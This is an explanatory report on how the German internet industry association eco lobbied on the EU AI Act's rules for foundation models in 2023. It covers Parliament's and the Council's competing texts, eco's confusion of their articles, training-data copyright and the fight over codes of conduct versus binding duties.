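# eco, the German internet industry association, and the EU AI Act's rules for foundation models in 2023

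## Who is eco, and what was being negotiated in 2023?

eco, in full eco – Verband der Internetwirtschaft (Association of the Internet Industry), is a German trade association of internet companies. In 2023 it lobbied on the Artificial Intelligence Act, the European Union's general law on AI, while the European Parliament, the Council (where the member states' governments sit) and the European Commission negotiated the final text. Much of that negotiation turned on foundation models. These are AI models that a developer trains on broad data and that others can then adapt to many tasks; the GPT models behind the chatbot ChatGPT are the best-known example. Parliament wanted the law to place duties on the companies that develop such models. eco preferred codes of conduct, meaning rules of behaviour that companies draw up or sign.

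### The association

eco began in Bonn in June 1995, and the name is short for "electronic commerce". Its first task was to run DE-CIX, an internet exchange in Frankfurt where network operators pass traffic directly to one another. DE-CIX is now a subsidiary with exchanges in Europe, Asia and North America. Political work followed in 1997. By the time of eco's *Gestalten Sie mit uns das Internet* (2022), a brochure for prospective members, the association had offices in Cologne, Berlin and Brussels. Oliver Süme chairs the board.

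eco calls itself the largest internet industry association in Europe and usually gives its size as about 1,000 companies from more than 70 countries. The exact number on 26 January 2023 was 991, according to the German Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2023), eco's entry in the German parliament's lobby register as it stood on 25 September of that year. Many of the members are network operators, hosting firms, data centres and domain registries, which mostly use or host AI and do not build large models.

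Some eco members build foundation models. *Membership Development* (2023), a page of eco's annual report, lists Google Germany, Meta, Microsoft Deutschland, Amazon Web Services, IBM and Huawei among eco's members. It does not list OpenAI, Anthropic or the two European start-ups that mattered most in the 2023 debate, Aleph Alpha of Germany and Mistral of France. eco last changed the page in July 2024, so it is good evidence of who belonged around that time but does not establish who was a member on a given day in 2023. Members coordinate eco's lobbying in a group for law and regulation, where companies that develop models and companies that only buy them can contribute to the same position papers.

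eco is a fairly small lobby. It declared between €580,001 and €590,000 of lobbying expenses for 2022 in the Bundestag register, and named six people who lobbied directly, across 53 fields of interest that ran from copyright to energy policy. The register covers lobbying of the Bundestag and the federal government. In the EU's separate register, eco declared between €50,000 and €99,999 for 2019.

eco is usually compared with Bitkom, the larger German digital industry association. *Lobbying*, a heise online article on the third birthday of the Bundestag register, put Bitkom's lobbying budget at almost €5 million and eco's at €700,000. The article gave no year for either figure, but eco's must be from after 2022, since it is well above what eco declared for that year. According to the same article, several of eco's members also outspent it, including Huawei at almost €3 million, Google Germany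 at €1.7 million and Microsoft at €1.66 million. Budgets are a rough guide to influence, though. Aleph Alpha spent between €30,000 and €40,000, yet its worries about regulation influenced the German government in November 2023.

### A law about uses

The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. It took what it called a risk-based approach, in which duties grow with the risk of how an AI system is used. Mayer Brown's *The European Union Proposes New Legal Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a law firm's summary from the following month, describes three classes of use, with unacceptable, high and low risk. The proposal banned the first class. For high-risk uses, many of them listed in an annex, it required risk management, documentation and a conformity assessment, among other things. A conformity assessment checks that a system meets the rules, and the Commission adapted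 it from EU product safety law. Most other uses carried few duties or none.

This works well for a product with one purpose but badly for a model with no fixed purpose. Suppose a developer trains a general language model and sells access to it, and a second company adapts the model for recruitment software that reads CVs and ranks job applicants. Ranking applicants is on the high-risk list, so the software is a high-risk system. The 2021 proposal placed the duties on the recruitment company, because it chose the purpose and put the product on the market. The model's developer had no duties, because a model that can write poems, summarise contracts or rank applicants has no listed use of its own.

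However, the recruitment company may be unable to do everything the law requires. It can test its own rankings and correct some faults, but it usually cannot see what text the model was trained on, and it cannot retrain the model if something in that text causes the rankings to disadvantage women. Only the developer can do those things. But if the high-risk duties moved to the developer, it would have to assess the risks of uses it has never heard of, because it does not know which customers will rank applicants and which will summarise contracts.

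Creative Commons, the non-profit behind the open copyright licences, argued in its June 2023 article *European Parliament Gives Green Light to AI Act* that companies further down the chain need enough information about the underlying model to deal with its risks. It also argued that developers of multi-purpose tools often cannot manage risk in ways designed for one narrow use. Legislators who agreed with both points still had to decide how much to require of the developer, and that was the question in 2023.

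### What eco had said before 2023

eco had taken a view on where risk arises well before foundation models became a political subject. In February 2020 the Commission published a White Paper on AI, a discussion document that preceded the proposal. eco's *Position Paper on the White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), dated 18 May, advised against "blanket ex-ante regulation", meaning general rules that companies must meet before they put a product on the market. eco wanted authorities to apply existing law properly, above all the General Data Protection Regulation, and to add rules for particular sectors where they found a need. Special laws for AI, it warned, could put digital services at a competitive disadvantage.

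In its 2020 paper, eco argued that the problems of an AI system depend on how it is used: an application can be harmless in principle but become critical once somebody builds it into a larger product or runs it in a particular environment. In the recruitment example, this would mean that the risk lies in ranking the applicants and that the language model is a neutral component. But eco also welcomed the Commission's plan to give each duty to whoever is best placed to meet it. For some duties, such as checking the training data, that would be the model's developer. eco was writing about AI in general in 2020 and did not discuss this case.

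It was also sceptical of how the White Paper sorted AI by risk. In its view, the criteria were so broad that they would cover most software already in use, and the examples, which included all of health care, energy and transport, set a very low bar for "high risk".

By April 2021 eco's tone was warmer. Its statement on the day of the proposal, *EU AI Package Paves the Way for Innovation and Billions in Economic Growth* (2021), welcomed the Commission's decision to refrain from blanket overregulation and concentrate on high-risk applications. Süme asked for strict standards in one area, biometrics, so that nobody need fear AI-based mass surveillance. The billions in the title come from a 2019 study by eco and the consultancy Arthur D. Little, supported by the Vodafone Institute, which put AI's potential for the German economy at €488 billion by 2025. This estimate assumes that companies across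 Germany would adopt AI everywhere they could, so it is better read as an upper bound than as a forecast.

eco followed the statement with a position paper on the proposal. As eco (2023) recalled in a later paper, of 7 July 2023, it had objected that the list of high-risk uses was too broad and loaded providers with unnecessary bureaucracy, and had asked for a better balance between justified rules and the promotion of innovation. The association had thus moved from doubting the need for an AI law to accepting one, provided that the heavy duties stayed with a narrow set of uses.

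### How models entered the draft

The 2021 proposal contained no provisions on general-purpose AI, the drafters' term for AI systems usable for many purposes. Such a system can combine a foundation model with ordinary software and a user interface, as ChatGPT does. Taylor Wessing (2023), a law firm that followed the talks, traces how the Council's position then changed under successive presidencies, which rotate among the member states every six months. Slovenia, which held the presidency in the second half of 2021, added an article that kept general-purpose AI outside the law until someone marketed or used it for a purpose the law covered. In the recruitment example, the duties would have stayed with the recruitment company.

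France, which held the Council presidency from January 2022, went further and proposed certain duties for general-purpose AI that companies *might* use in a high-risk system or as a component of one. Under this proposal, a developer could have duties merely because its AI might be used to rank applicants. According to Taylor Wessing, the Czech presidency that followed proposed that such AI should meet all the duties of a high-risk system.

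The Council settled its position on 6 December 2022. OpenAI had released ChatGPT six days earlier, too late to shape that text. Parliament was still drafting. Over the following months, its members turned most of their political attention to foundation models and to generative AI, which produces text or images. Their version introduced the term "foundation model" into the draft law and set duties for these models whatever their eventual use, so a developer would have had obligations before any recruitment company used its model. Parliament adopted this position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions.

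### The trilogue, and where eco could press its case

Parliament, the Council and the Commission opened their final talks at nine o'clock that evening. Such talks, in which the three institutions agree the final text of an EU law behind closed doors, are called trilogues. Parliament sends a team led by its rapporteurs, the members responsible for the proposal. The country that holds the Council presidency speaks for the Council, and from July to December 2023 that was Spain. The Commission defends its proposal but also mediates and drafts compromises. Between the political meetings, officials work through the text article by article, and the presidency asks the other governments what they will accept. A deal is provisional until Parliament and the Council have each approved it.

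Belgium would take over the presidency in January 2024 and voters would elect a new Parliament in June, so a failure in December could have delayed the law considerably or kept it from passing at all. After the meeting of 24 October the negotiators seemed close to a tiered approach, with some duties for all foundation models and more for the most powerful. On 9 November Germany, France and Italy came out against binding rules for these models, and Parliament's representatives reportedly broke off a technical meeting two hours early. The Commission offered a compromise text on 19 November. The last round began on 6 December and ended in a deal on 8 December.

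A national association has no seat at any of these meetings, but it can reach the people who do in several ways. For eco, the most direct was through the federal ministries in Berlin. The Council adopts most laws by qualified majority, which requires at least 15 of the 27 states, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. Germany, France and Italy together have well over 35 per cent, so with one more country they could block a text. A German association that persuades its own government can therefore affect the whole negotiation, even after the Council has settled its formal position, because governments can still shift quickly, as they did in November.

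eco's methods suit this route. In its more recent register entry, the German Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), the association describes publishing position papers, sending them to members of the Bundestag and to the government where needed, taking part in hearings and holding talks with ministries. The Bundestag takes no part in a trilogue, though its members can put pressure on German ministers.

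Members of the European Parliament were the other obvious audience for lobbying. Before June 2023, lobbyists could ask them for amendments. After that, the realistic request was for Parliament's negotiators to drop or trim a provision. To gain access in Brussels, eco also works with EuroISPA, a European federation of internet service providers that it helped found.

Associations can also write jointly, which lets a small one draw on the influence of the others. Agence Europe's *AI Act, fourteen organisations from industry sector call on European Parliament* reports that, before Parliament's vote, the carmakers' association ACEA, the retail association EuroCommerce, the software group BSA and eleven others urged Parliament to stay close to the Commission's original proposal. eco signed a separate joint statement on 27 November 2023, during the dispute over foundation models.

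eco made its main contribution earlier, in its position paper of 7 July. The trilogue had begun three weeks before, and Parliament and the Council had both fixed their mandates, so eco commented on two finished texts, article by article.

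## What did eco object to in Parliament's rules for foundation models?

eco made two main objections. It did not want the law to treat foundation models as high-risk in general, and it did not want developers to have to disclose all their training data. Parliament had proposed neither. It put its duties for model developers in a separate article, 28b, which left the models outside the high-risk class and asked for a summary of copyrighted training data. eco's objection about high-risk status fits the Council's text much better, and eco appears to have confused the two texts.

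### Parliament's duties for developers

Article 28b applied to the "provider" of a foundation model, usually the company that develops it. Under the adopted text, which is available on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of legal documents, a provider had to do seven things:

- Identify the reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, reduce them through design and testing, and document any that remained.
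- Use only datasets under proper data governance, which included checking the sources for suitability and possible bias.
- Achieve "appropriate levels" of performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility, safety and cybersecurity, and test for them extensively, for example by having independent experts evaluate the model.
- Reduce the use of energy and other resources in line with technical standards, once these existed, and make consumption measurable.
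- Write technical documentation and instructions that would let companies building on the model meet their own duties.
- Set up a quality management system.
- Register the model in an EU database.

Researchers call a model interpretable if people can work out why it produces a given output, and corrigible if people can correct it or shut it down. The provider also had to keep the technical documentation available to national authorities for ten years.

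Providers of generative models also had to disclose that an AI system had produced the content, build in safeguards against output that breaks EU law, and publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their use of copyrighted training data.

These duties applied regardless of how the provider distributed the model, so a research group that released a model under an open-source licence had the same duties as a company that sold access to one. Article 28b set no threshold for a model's size or computing power. Parliament excluded models that can only do a narrow range of tasks, and it let providers experiment with how they ran their quality management. It also conceded in a recital (an explanatory paragraph at the start of an EU law) that expertise in assessing foundation models was lacking and that methods for outside audits were still under development.

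The question that mattered most to eco was whether foundation models would count as high-risk. Parliament wrote in another recital that the duties "do not amount to considering foundation models as high risk AI systems". The law firm Sidley read the text the same way in *European Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise Text Covering Foundation and Generative AI* (2023), advising that neither foundation models nor generative AI would be high-risk by default, though either could become so depending on how it was used.

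In the recruitment example, the developer of the language model would have had to look for bias in its training data before release and pass documentation on to its customers. The recruitment company would have had the duties for high-risk systems. Under Parliament's Article 28, anyone who substantially modified a general-purpose system so that it became high-risk counted as the provider of the high-risk system. The original developer then had to supply technical documentation, access and other help, and the same applied when a company built a foundation model directly into a high-risk system.

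### The Council's rule for general-purpose AI

The Council of the EU had taken a different approach six months earlier. Article 4b(1) of its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) applied the requirements for high-risk systems to general-purpose AI systems that "may be used" as high-risk systems or as components of them. The Commission would first adapt those requirements to general-purpose AI, within 18 months of the law's entry into force. It would do so through implementing acts, which are detailed rules that it adopts under the supervision of the member states.

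As in the earlier French draft, a possible high-risk use was enough to trigger obligations. The developer of a general language model would have had to assess its own system against the adapted requirements and give the recruitment company the information it needed.

Article 4c exempted a developer from the rule if it excluded all high-risk uses in its instructions, provided that it did so in good faith and had no sufficient reason to expect misuse. If it later learned of misuse, it had to act against it. The exemption was therefore no use to a developer that wanted to sell to customers with high-risk uses, such as recruiters.

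Spain's Council presidency compared Parliament's approach with the Council's in a note to the other governments dated 28 November 2023 (Council of the EU, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*). Parliament wanted to regulate foundation models before anyone had built them into a product and wrote the requirements into the law itself, while the Council targeted systems with a possible high-risk use and left the details to the Commission. The presidency thought the two institutions had the same concerns and objectives.

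### What eco asked for

eco's *Position Paper on the proposal for a regulation of the European Parliament* (2023), the paper of 7 July, is six pages long and covers most of the draft law. It includes some requests for stricter rules, such as a complete ban on biometric surveillance in public spaces. The treatment of foundation models takes up two paragraphs and a short section on copyright.

eco did not ask the negotiators to leave these models out of the law. It wrote that covering general-purpose AI could make sense as long as the additional bureaucracy stayed low. This was a softer line than that of Bitkom, the larger German association. In Bitkom's *Comment on the Council’s General Approach* (2022), written seven months earlier, Bitkom opposed including general-purpose AI at all, because it thought that this undermined the risk-based approach. It wanted the law to guarantee cooperation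 between model developers and the companies that build on their models. eco used the same argument about the risk-based approach, but only against treating the models as generally high-risk. It did not say how much bureaucracy would be too much.

eco proposed that the high-risk duties should apply to a system only if it poses a high risk to the interests that the law protects and one can reasonably assume that it will be used in a high-risk area.

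The recruitment company clearly meets both conditions, because its software exists to rank applicants and a biased ranking can violate their right to equal treatment. The language model is harder to judge, because a developer with 100,000 business customers can be almost certain that at least one will use it to rank applicants. If that is enough for a reasonable assumption, the test covers nearly every successful model, which is the result eco wanted to avoid. eco presumably meant that the developer must have a specific reason to expect the use, for example because it advertises the model to personnel departments. On that reading, all the high-risk duties fall on the recruitment company rather than the developer of a general model.

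Parliament's text led to much the same result. Under its Article 6(2), a system on the high-risk list counted as high-risk only if it posed a significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. A provider that thought its system posed no such risk could notify the authorities, who had three months to object. eco supported this filter in principle, though it found terms such as "health" and "environment" too abstract. So eco and Parliament mostly agreed about who should have the high-risk duties, but they could still disagree about the separate list of duties in Article 28b.

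eco never discussed that article by number. Apart from its objection to disclosing training data, the paper does not show which of the duties eco would have accepted. Some of its complaints about the rules for high-risk systems would carry over. Article 28b used the same abstract terms, for instance, and added democracy and the rule of law. eco also doubted that developers could fully explain an AI system's decisions, and Article 28b required interpretability, although only at an "appropriate" level. However, eco welcomed the fact that the risk management rules for high-risk systems covered only reasonably foreseeable risks, and Article 28b had the same limit. It also accepted that transparency and the monitoring of risks help to create trust.

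### The mistake about Article 4a

eco did cite one provision on general-purpose AI by number. According to the paper, "Article 4a of the parliamentary report" put general-purpose systems into the high-risk category if somebody could use them for one of the listed purposes. eco feared that very restrictive requirements would therefore extend to a large number of systems, and that providers could not tell in advance whether their own was among them.

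Parliament's Article 4a contained no such rule. It set out six general principles for all AI systems: human oversight, technical robustness, privacy, transparency, non-discrimination, and social and environmental well-being. It referred providers of foundation models to Articles 28 to 28b for how to comply.

The rule that eco described is almost certainly Article 4b(1) of the Council's text. The Council had also added an Article 4a, at the start of its chapter on general-purpose AI, which may explain the confusion. Even as a description of Article 4b(1), eco's account was a little too strong. The Council applied an adapted version of the high-risk requirements to these systems without formally classifying them as high-risk, and eco mentioned neither the adaptation nor the exemption in Article 4c. Still, the practical difference could have been small for a developer that wanted to keep its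 high-risk customers.

eco's worry was thus reasonable, but it was about a rule that the governments had written. The member states' ambassadors to the EU, including Germany's, had agreed unanimously in November 2022 to send the text to their ministers. The government that eco could reach most easily had therefore accepted the rule that eco attributed to Parliament.

### Does the risk lie in the use or in the model?

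eco's detailed objections rested on its 2020 argument that risk depends on use, which it now applied to foundation models. This is a good argument against classing all foundation models as high-risk. For example, a model might tend to associate engineers with men. If a novelist uses it to draft a scene, the worst result is a stale character, but if a recruitment company uses it to rank applicants for an engineering job, women may lose the chance of an interview. The developer cannot know how much this fault matters without knowing how the model will be used.

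The Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit organisation behind the Firefox browser, made the opposing case in a 2023 letter to Parliament's lead negotiators, though not specifically in reply to eco. It agreed that some risks depend on context and must be handled by the companies building applications, but argued that others "can best — or only — be addressed upstream" by the model's original developer. Mozilla had made a related point earlier that year in a brief signed by more than 60 AI experts and 12 institutions, which described foundation models as carrying inherent risks to people's rights and safety. Parliament justified Article 28b on similar grounds, saying that companies further down the chain have no control over how a developer builds the model.

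If a hundred recruitment companies built on the same model, each would have to look for the same fault, and some would miss it. The developer could remove it once, for all of them. This fits the principle, which eco had welcomed in 2020, that each duty should go to whoever is best placed to meet it.

A harder problem was how to check compliance with Article 28b. A provider had to reach "appropriate" levels of safety and performance, but a level that suits drafting fiction may be far too low for ranking applicants. Mozilla supported the duties but warned that Parliament relied heavily on benchmarks, standard tests for comparing models. These can quickly go out of date, do not cover many of the risks and often come from the developers themselves. Parliament had also not specified who would count as an independent expert, and Mozilla feared that involving experts could become a box-ticking exercise.

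eco's argument therefore supports keeping the high-risk duties with the company that chooses the use. It does not show that developers should have no duties at all, and in July 2023 eco did not claim that. Mozilla's letter was in fact more critical of the Council than of Parliament on this point. It objected that under Article 4c, a developer could give up responsibility for its model with a boilerplate legal disclaimer.

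### Copyright and training data

eco's clearest disagreement with Article 28b was about the summary of copyrighted training data. Its starting point was the EU Copyright Directive of 2019, which allows text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material. Under Article 4 of the directive, anyone with lawful access to a work may mine it unless the rights holder has opted out. eco considered this rule still fit for purpose. It also called for fair compensation that reflects the value of the data for the finished AI system, and for a copyright law better adapted to the digital age. But it rejected the disclosure duties as impracticable, and in its conclusion it called a "full disclosure requirement" neither practicable, necessary nor appropriate.

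Parliament had asked for a published summary, not full disclosure, so a provider could have complied by naming its main collections of text and images without listing every work. eco's objection that the duty was impractical was stronger. Copyright in the EU arises without registration, so a developer that collects billions of web pages cannot check a register to see which are protected. Parliament also did not explain when a summary would be "sufficiently detailed", so a strict authority could have demanded a great deal.

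eco's requests are in some tension with each other. Authors who opt out need to know whether a developer respected that choice, and authors who want compensation need to know that a developer used their work. eco itself described the purpose of disclosure as letting rights holders refuse permission or charge fees. It did not propose another way to give them this information, or say who should pay the compensation or how to calculate it.

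eco also wrote that the files in question "are only used for training and are not copied". This is hard to reconcile with its support for the opt-out, because developers need an exception from copyright only if mining involves copying. German courts have since examined the question, and they distinguish between collecting the training data and storing works in the finished model.

The main case on collecting the data concerns LAION, a German non-profit that builds datasets for AI training. In 2021 it downloaded a picture by the photographer Robert Kneschke, who sued. A Hamburg court held in 2024 that LAION had reproduced the picture, as Law360 reported, but that the exceptions for data mining covered this, partly because LAION was doing scientific research. Hamburg's higher court dismissed Kneschke's appeal on 10 December 2025. According to *AI training copyright part 2*, by the law firm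 Freshfields, the judges found that LAION could rely on both the scientific exception and the general one, and that Kneschke's opt-out had not been machine-readable. They allowed a further appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

In two cases brought by GEMA, the German collecting society for music, a Munich court has ruled on what the finished model contains. In the first, against OpenAI, the court decided on 11 November 2025 that a language model that has memorised song lyrics contains a reproduction of them. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*, explains that the court accepted the data mining exception for copies that developers make while preparing training data, but not for training the model itself.

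The second ruling, of 31 July 2026, was against Suno, a US company whose AI generates music. The same court again held that memorisation is reproduction that the exception does not cover, according to Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing*. PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty* reports that the court ordered Suno to stop storing six songs as parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. The OpenAI ruling is under appeal, according to Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* (2026), and the Suno judgment is not yet final, according to the law firm CMS.

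Court rulings have gone against eco's statement that training does not involve copying. They have been more favourable to its legal position, since judges in both cities accepted that the mining exception can cover the collection of training data. The Munich rulings concern works that a model memorised and could reproduce, and do not establish that a model contains a copy of everything in its training data. eco could not have known of these decisions in July 2023, but the need for an exception already suggested that copying takes place.

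eco has continued to defend the opt-out: in eco's *Europe’s AI Innovation Needs Legal Certainty in Copyright Law* (2026), a statement of 12 March, it called machine-readable objections practical and effective and warned against reopening the basic compromises of copyright law.

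## Why did eco prefer codes of conduct to binding duties?

eco believed that companies can fit codes of conduct to their own products, revise them faster than a legislature revises a law, and coordinate them with partners outside Europe. It made this case in September 2023, almost two months before France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct for foundation models. eco's request was more modest than theirs, though. It wanted codes in addition to state regulation, and it did not say that they should replace binding duties for foundation models.

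### The guidelines of September 2023

On 26 September, eco (2023) published eight guidelines on how Europe should handle AI. In one of them, it asked for support for companies and other interested parties that develop codes of conduct. eco said some existing voluntary commitments had worked in practice, but it named none.

eco's first reason was that codes often fit "specific business models and use cases". Recruitment companies, for example, could agree on how to test a ranking for bias against women, and they would probably know more about this than the officials who draft a general law. The argument is weaker for foundation models, which have no single use case for a code to fit.

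The argument about speed suits foundation models better. eco expected codes to respond faster to new technology than state regulation can, and the history of the AI Act supports this. The EU institutions were still negotiating rules for general-purpose AI more than two years after the Commission proposed the Act.

eco also wanted to coordinate codes internationally, through the OECD or the EU-US Trade and Technology Council, a forum for talks between Brussels and Washington. It was worried about competition. It put the American share of large AI models at 73 per cent and the Chinese share at 15 per cent, and it did not want European companies to face much more complicated rules than their rivals elsewhere. This is only partly an argument against a European law, since the AI Act also binds American and Chinese companies that sell in the EU. A small European developer may still suffer more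 from it, because it has less revenue to cover the cost of compliance.

eco attached conditions to its request. Associations and standardisation bodies should help to write the codes, so that they would be practical and all relevant parties would have a say, and the EU should support and recognise the result. eco did not explain what recognition would mean. It could mean that a company following the code counts as complying with the law, or merely that the company may advertise the fact. Nor did eco say who would check whether companies kept their promises, or what would happen if they broke them.

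eco placed codes alongside government regulation and called them a flexible alternative to it only "in some areas", which it did not specify. The passages on codes do not mention foundation models. Elsewhere in the guidelines, eco rejected full disclosure duties for the developers of these models, adding the objection that disclosure could undermine trade secrets to its earlier ones. But it also wanted manufacturers to state what a system can do and what they designed it for, and it did not say whether a law or a code should require this.

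### How the tiered approach broke down

When eco published its guidelines, the trilogue was still moving towards binding rules. On 5 November the Spanish presidency put the tiered approach into a draft, which Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023) summarises. All providers of foundation models would have had to document their models' performance and limits and show that they complied with copyright law. Providers of the most powerful models would also have had to register them in an EU database, assess their systemic (society-wide) risks and undergo audits.

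The draft also addressed the recruitment company's problem. A provider that licensed a general-purpose AI system to a customer for a high-risk use would have had to name the possible high-risk uses and give the customer the information needed to comply with the Act.

The negotiators had not agreed which models were the "most powerful". The Council wanted the Commission to set the criteria within 18 months of the law's entry into force. Parliament wanted them in the Act itself, because it did not want to give up such an important decision.

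Germany, France and Italy rejected binding rules on 9 November. The dispute became public the next day, when Euractiv, a news site on EU politics, reported that the whole law was at risk. Euractiv recalled this in *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023).

Several accounts attribute the change of course to two start-ups, Aleph Alpha and Mistral. According to Taylor Wessing, both feared that heavy regulation would put them at a disadvantage just as they were starting to catch up with American and Chinese developers. Aleph Alpha had recently secured funding commitments of $500 million. *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* (Meyer, 2023) points to the companies' political connections. The German government championed Aleph Alpha, whose investors included SAP and Bosch. Mistral's co-founder Cédric O, who had been President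 Macron's digital minister until 2022, led its lobbying.

This is good evidence that the companies had access and a motive, but it does not show how much they changed the governments' minds, and Meyer says only that a domestic motive is likely. It is also a little odd that European start-ups opposed tiers whose strictest duties would fall mainly on their American rivals. One explanation, given in The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation*, is that the three governments worried customers would trust smaller European providers less if only the large ones had to follow the rules.

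Larger companies were also lobbying against the tiers. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reported on 17 November that the German and French industry federations, BDI and MEDEF, had written to the negotiators to oppose the tiers.

### How mandatory self-regulation would have worked

The following day, Italy, France and Germany circulated their alternative, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). They argued that the law should regulate applications of AI and general-purpose AI *systems*, because the risks lie there. For foundation models, they opposed "un-tested norms" and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct".

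The codes could follow principles that the G7 countries had agreed in their Hiroshima process, which had produced a voluntary code for AI developers at the end of October. The mandatory part was a model card, in which the developer would explain how its model works, what it can do and what its limits are. Every foundation model would need one, whatever its size, because the governments rejected a two-tier approach. As examples of what the card could contain, the paper lists the number of parameters, the intended use, the results of studies on bias, and red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses.

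A governance body could help write guidelines and check how developers applied the cards. Companies could report breaches to it, and it would publish suspected violations. No sanctions would apply at first. If developers repeatedly broke the transparency rules during an observation period and did not correct the problem, "a sanction system could then be set up" after an analysis of the failures and an impact assessment.

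Suppose a developer's own tests show that its language model associates engineers with men, and the developer leaves this off the model card. A recruitment company notices the pattern in its rankings and reports the developer. The governance body publishes the suspected breach, which may embarrass the developer and drive away customers, but the body cannot fine the developer if it does nothing. Other developers may have to commit similar breaches before the EU considers creating a penalty. In the meantime, the recruitment company still has to meet its own duties for high-risk systems.

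The joint paper was stricter than eco's September proposal in one respect, because eco's codes were voluntary and would not have required any company to publish anything. eco also wanted associations, standardisation bodies and other interested parties to write the codes together, whereas the three governments based the model cards on best practice among developers. Companies that build on the models, which probably outnumbered developers among eco's members, had no stated role in writing the model cards.

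Reuters' *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation* (2023) reported that the three countries' paper was expected to speed up the negotiations. It had the opposite effect in Parliament, where an official told Euractiv that it was "a declaration of war". A few days earlier, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*, Parliament's co-rapporteur Brando Benifei had considered whether removing foundation models from the text and leaving them to later implementing acts might break the deadlock, but he did not want to delegate the matter this way.

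The Commission's compromise of 19 November kept two tiers but softened the duties, and it replaced the term "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model". All providers would have had to document their models, for example in model cards. Providers of models that posed a systemic risk would have had further monitoring duties, and the Commission would at first have measured that risk by computing power. The Commission would also have drawn up non-binding codes of practice explaining how to comply. Taylor Wessing notes that the text did not mention sanctions.

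The Commission and the three governments wanted compulsory model cards, but they disagreed about the tiers and how much of the scheme belonged in the law. Another technical meeting on 27 November ended without progress, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*. The Spanish presidency said it would not go beyond codes of conduct. Parliament's negotiators could accept a code only alongside basic duties for all providers, such as passing on technical information. They also wanted binding rules on testing and cybersecurity for models with systemic risk.

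### What eco signed on 27 November

On the same day, eco and five other associations that represent technology companies issued a statement to the negotiators, BSA's *Joint Industry Statement on the EU AI Act* (2023). The other five were BSA, CCIA, the Developers Alliance, DOT Europe and ITI.

The six objected to labelling models as "highly capable" or "high impact" by criteria that "are not clearly linked to the level of risk". A threshold based on computing power, for example, would miss a small model that ranks job applicants badly. But capability does have some bearing on risk, because a fault in a powerful model that thousands of companies use can spread much further than a fault in an obscure one. The signatories wanted any measure to reflect the scientific consensus and to follow consultation with industry, academics and civil society, but they did not rule out a threshold.

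They also asked for a "co-regulatory process", in which companies and outside experts could inform the governance of AI under the Act. In co-regulation, lawmakers usually set the aims and the affected parties help work out the details, so it involves some public rules. The statement refers to "any obligations designed for AI Foundation Models" and includes no request for the negotiators to abandon them.

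The third request was for the Act itself to "formalize a mechanism" for developers to tell the companies that deploy a model about its capabilities and limitations. This would have helped the recruitment company and was close to the basic duty that Parliament's negotiators were demanding that day. The statement leaves open whether developers would have to answer every reasonable request or could decide for themselves what was "relevant and necessary".

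BSA and its co-signatories did not mention the joint paper, model cards or codes of conduct, so eco's signature is not evidence that it supported the three governments' scheme. eco does not appear to have published its own statement on the joint paper in November. Its first documented explicit support came on 12 December, after the deal.

eco endorsed the statement of 27 November but may have had little part in drafting it, so the wording may not reflect eco's own reasoning. Four days earlier, DigitalEurope (2023), a European technology association, had published a joint industry letter that also attacked the "high-impact" label. One sentence about copyright is almost identical in the two texts.

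### Other German associations

Bitkom sided more clearly with the joint paper. In its press release *Künstliche Intelligenz* (23 November 2023), its president, Ralf Wintergerst, supported the paper and called tiered regulation the wrong approach. He argued that a model's size does not measure its risk. He also thought thoroughness mattered more than speed, at a time when a delay could have endangered the law.

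The German AI Association (2023), which represents more than 400 mostly small AI companies, only partly agreed with the three governments. It shared their focus on applications and rejected tiers based on computing power. But it also worried about the companies that deploy foundation models, which outnumber the developers and often have few resources. Without adequate documentation, such a company may be liable for faults it could not have discovered. The association warned that this could put customers off European models and favour large developers, which can afford to cover their customers' legal risks. On 30 November it therefore called for a defined list of minimum requirements for model developers, and it supported the spirit of the Commission's compromise on this point.

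DIHK, the umbrella organisation of Germany's 79 chambers of industry and commerce, was the most sceptical about codes. DIHK (2023) was commenting on the G7 code, since its paper came out on 15 November, three days before the joint paper. It welcomed the code as a contribution to safety and transparency but said that it should not replace important transparency requirements, which had to apply to foundation models too. It argued that companies needed "reliable and binding rules" to compete on equal terms.

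DIHK considered Parliament's Article 28b disproportionate and the two-tier approach immature. It feared that developers might deliberately build weaker models to stay below the threshold. If there had to be rules for foundation models, DIHK wanted them to concentrate on transparency.

The differences fit the associations' memberships fairly well. Companies in almost every trade belong to DIHK's chambers by law, and most of them will buy AI rather than build it, so they depend on what developers tell them. The German AI Association and eco both have members that build AI and members that buy it. The statement eco signed on 27 November is closer to the German AI Association's position than to Bitkom's, since it opposed the proposed tiers but called for the law to ensure that deployers receive information.

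### The case against self-regulation

On 28 November a group of AI experts sent the German government a letter against leaving foundation models out of the law. They warned that people would regard a weakened or failed AI Act as "a historic failure". Jascha Bareis quotes the letter in Verfassungsblog's *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023) and argues at greater length against the joint paper. Germany's data protection authorities also opposed self-regulation and called for rules on the models, as Table.Media reported on 30 November.

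Bareis mainly objects that a rule is hardly mandatory if nobody can punish a breach. Bareis adds that technology companies have long published ethical principles to escape legal regulation, and that they took responsibility for hate speech on their platforms only once the law required it. The joint paper provided for somewhat more enforcement than Bareis suggests. It included a body that could check the model cards and publish suspected breaches, and it left open the possibility of sanctions later. But the governments wrote only that the body "could" check the cards, and they set no end date for the observation period.

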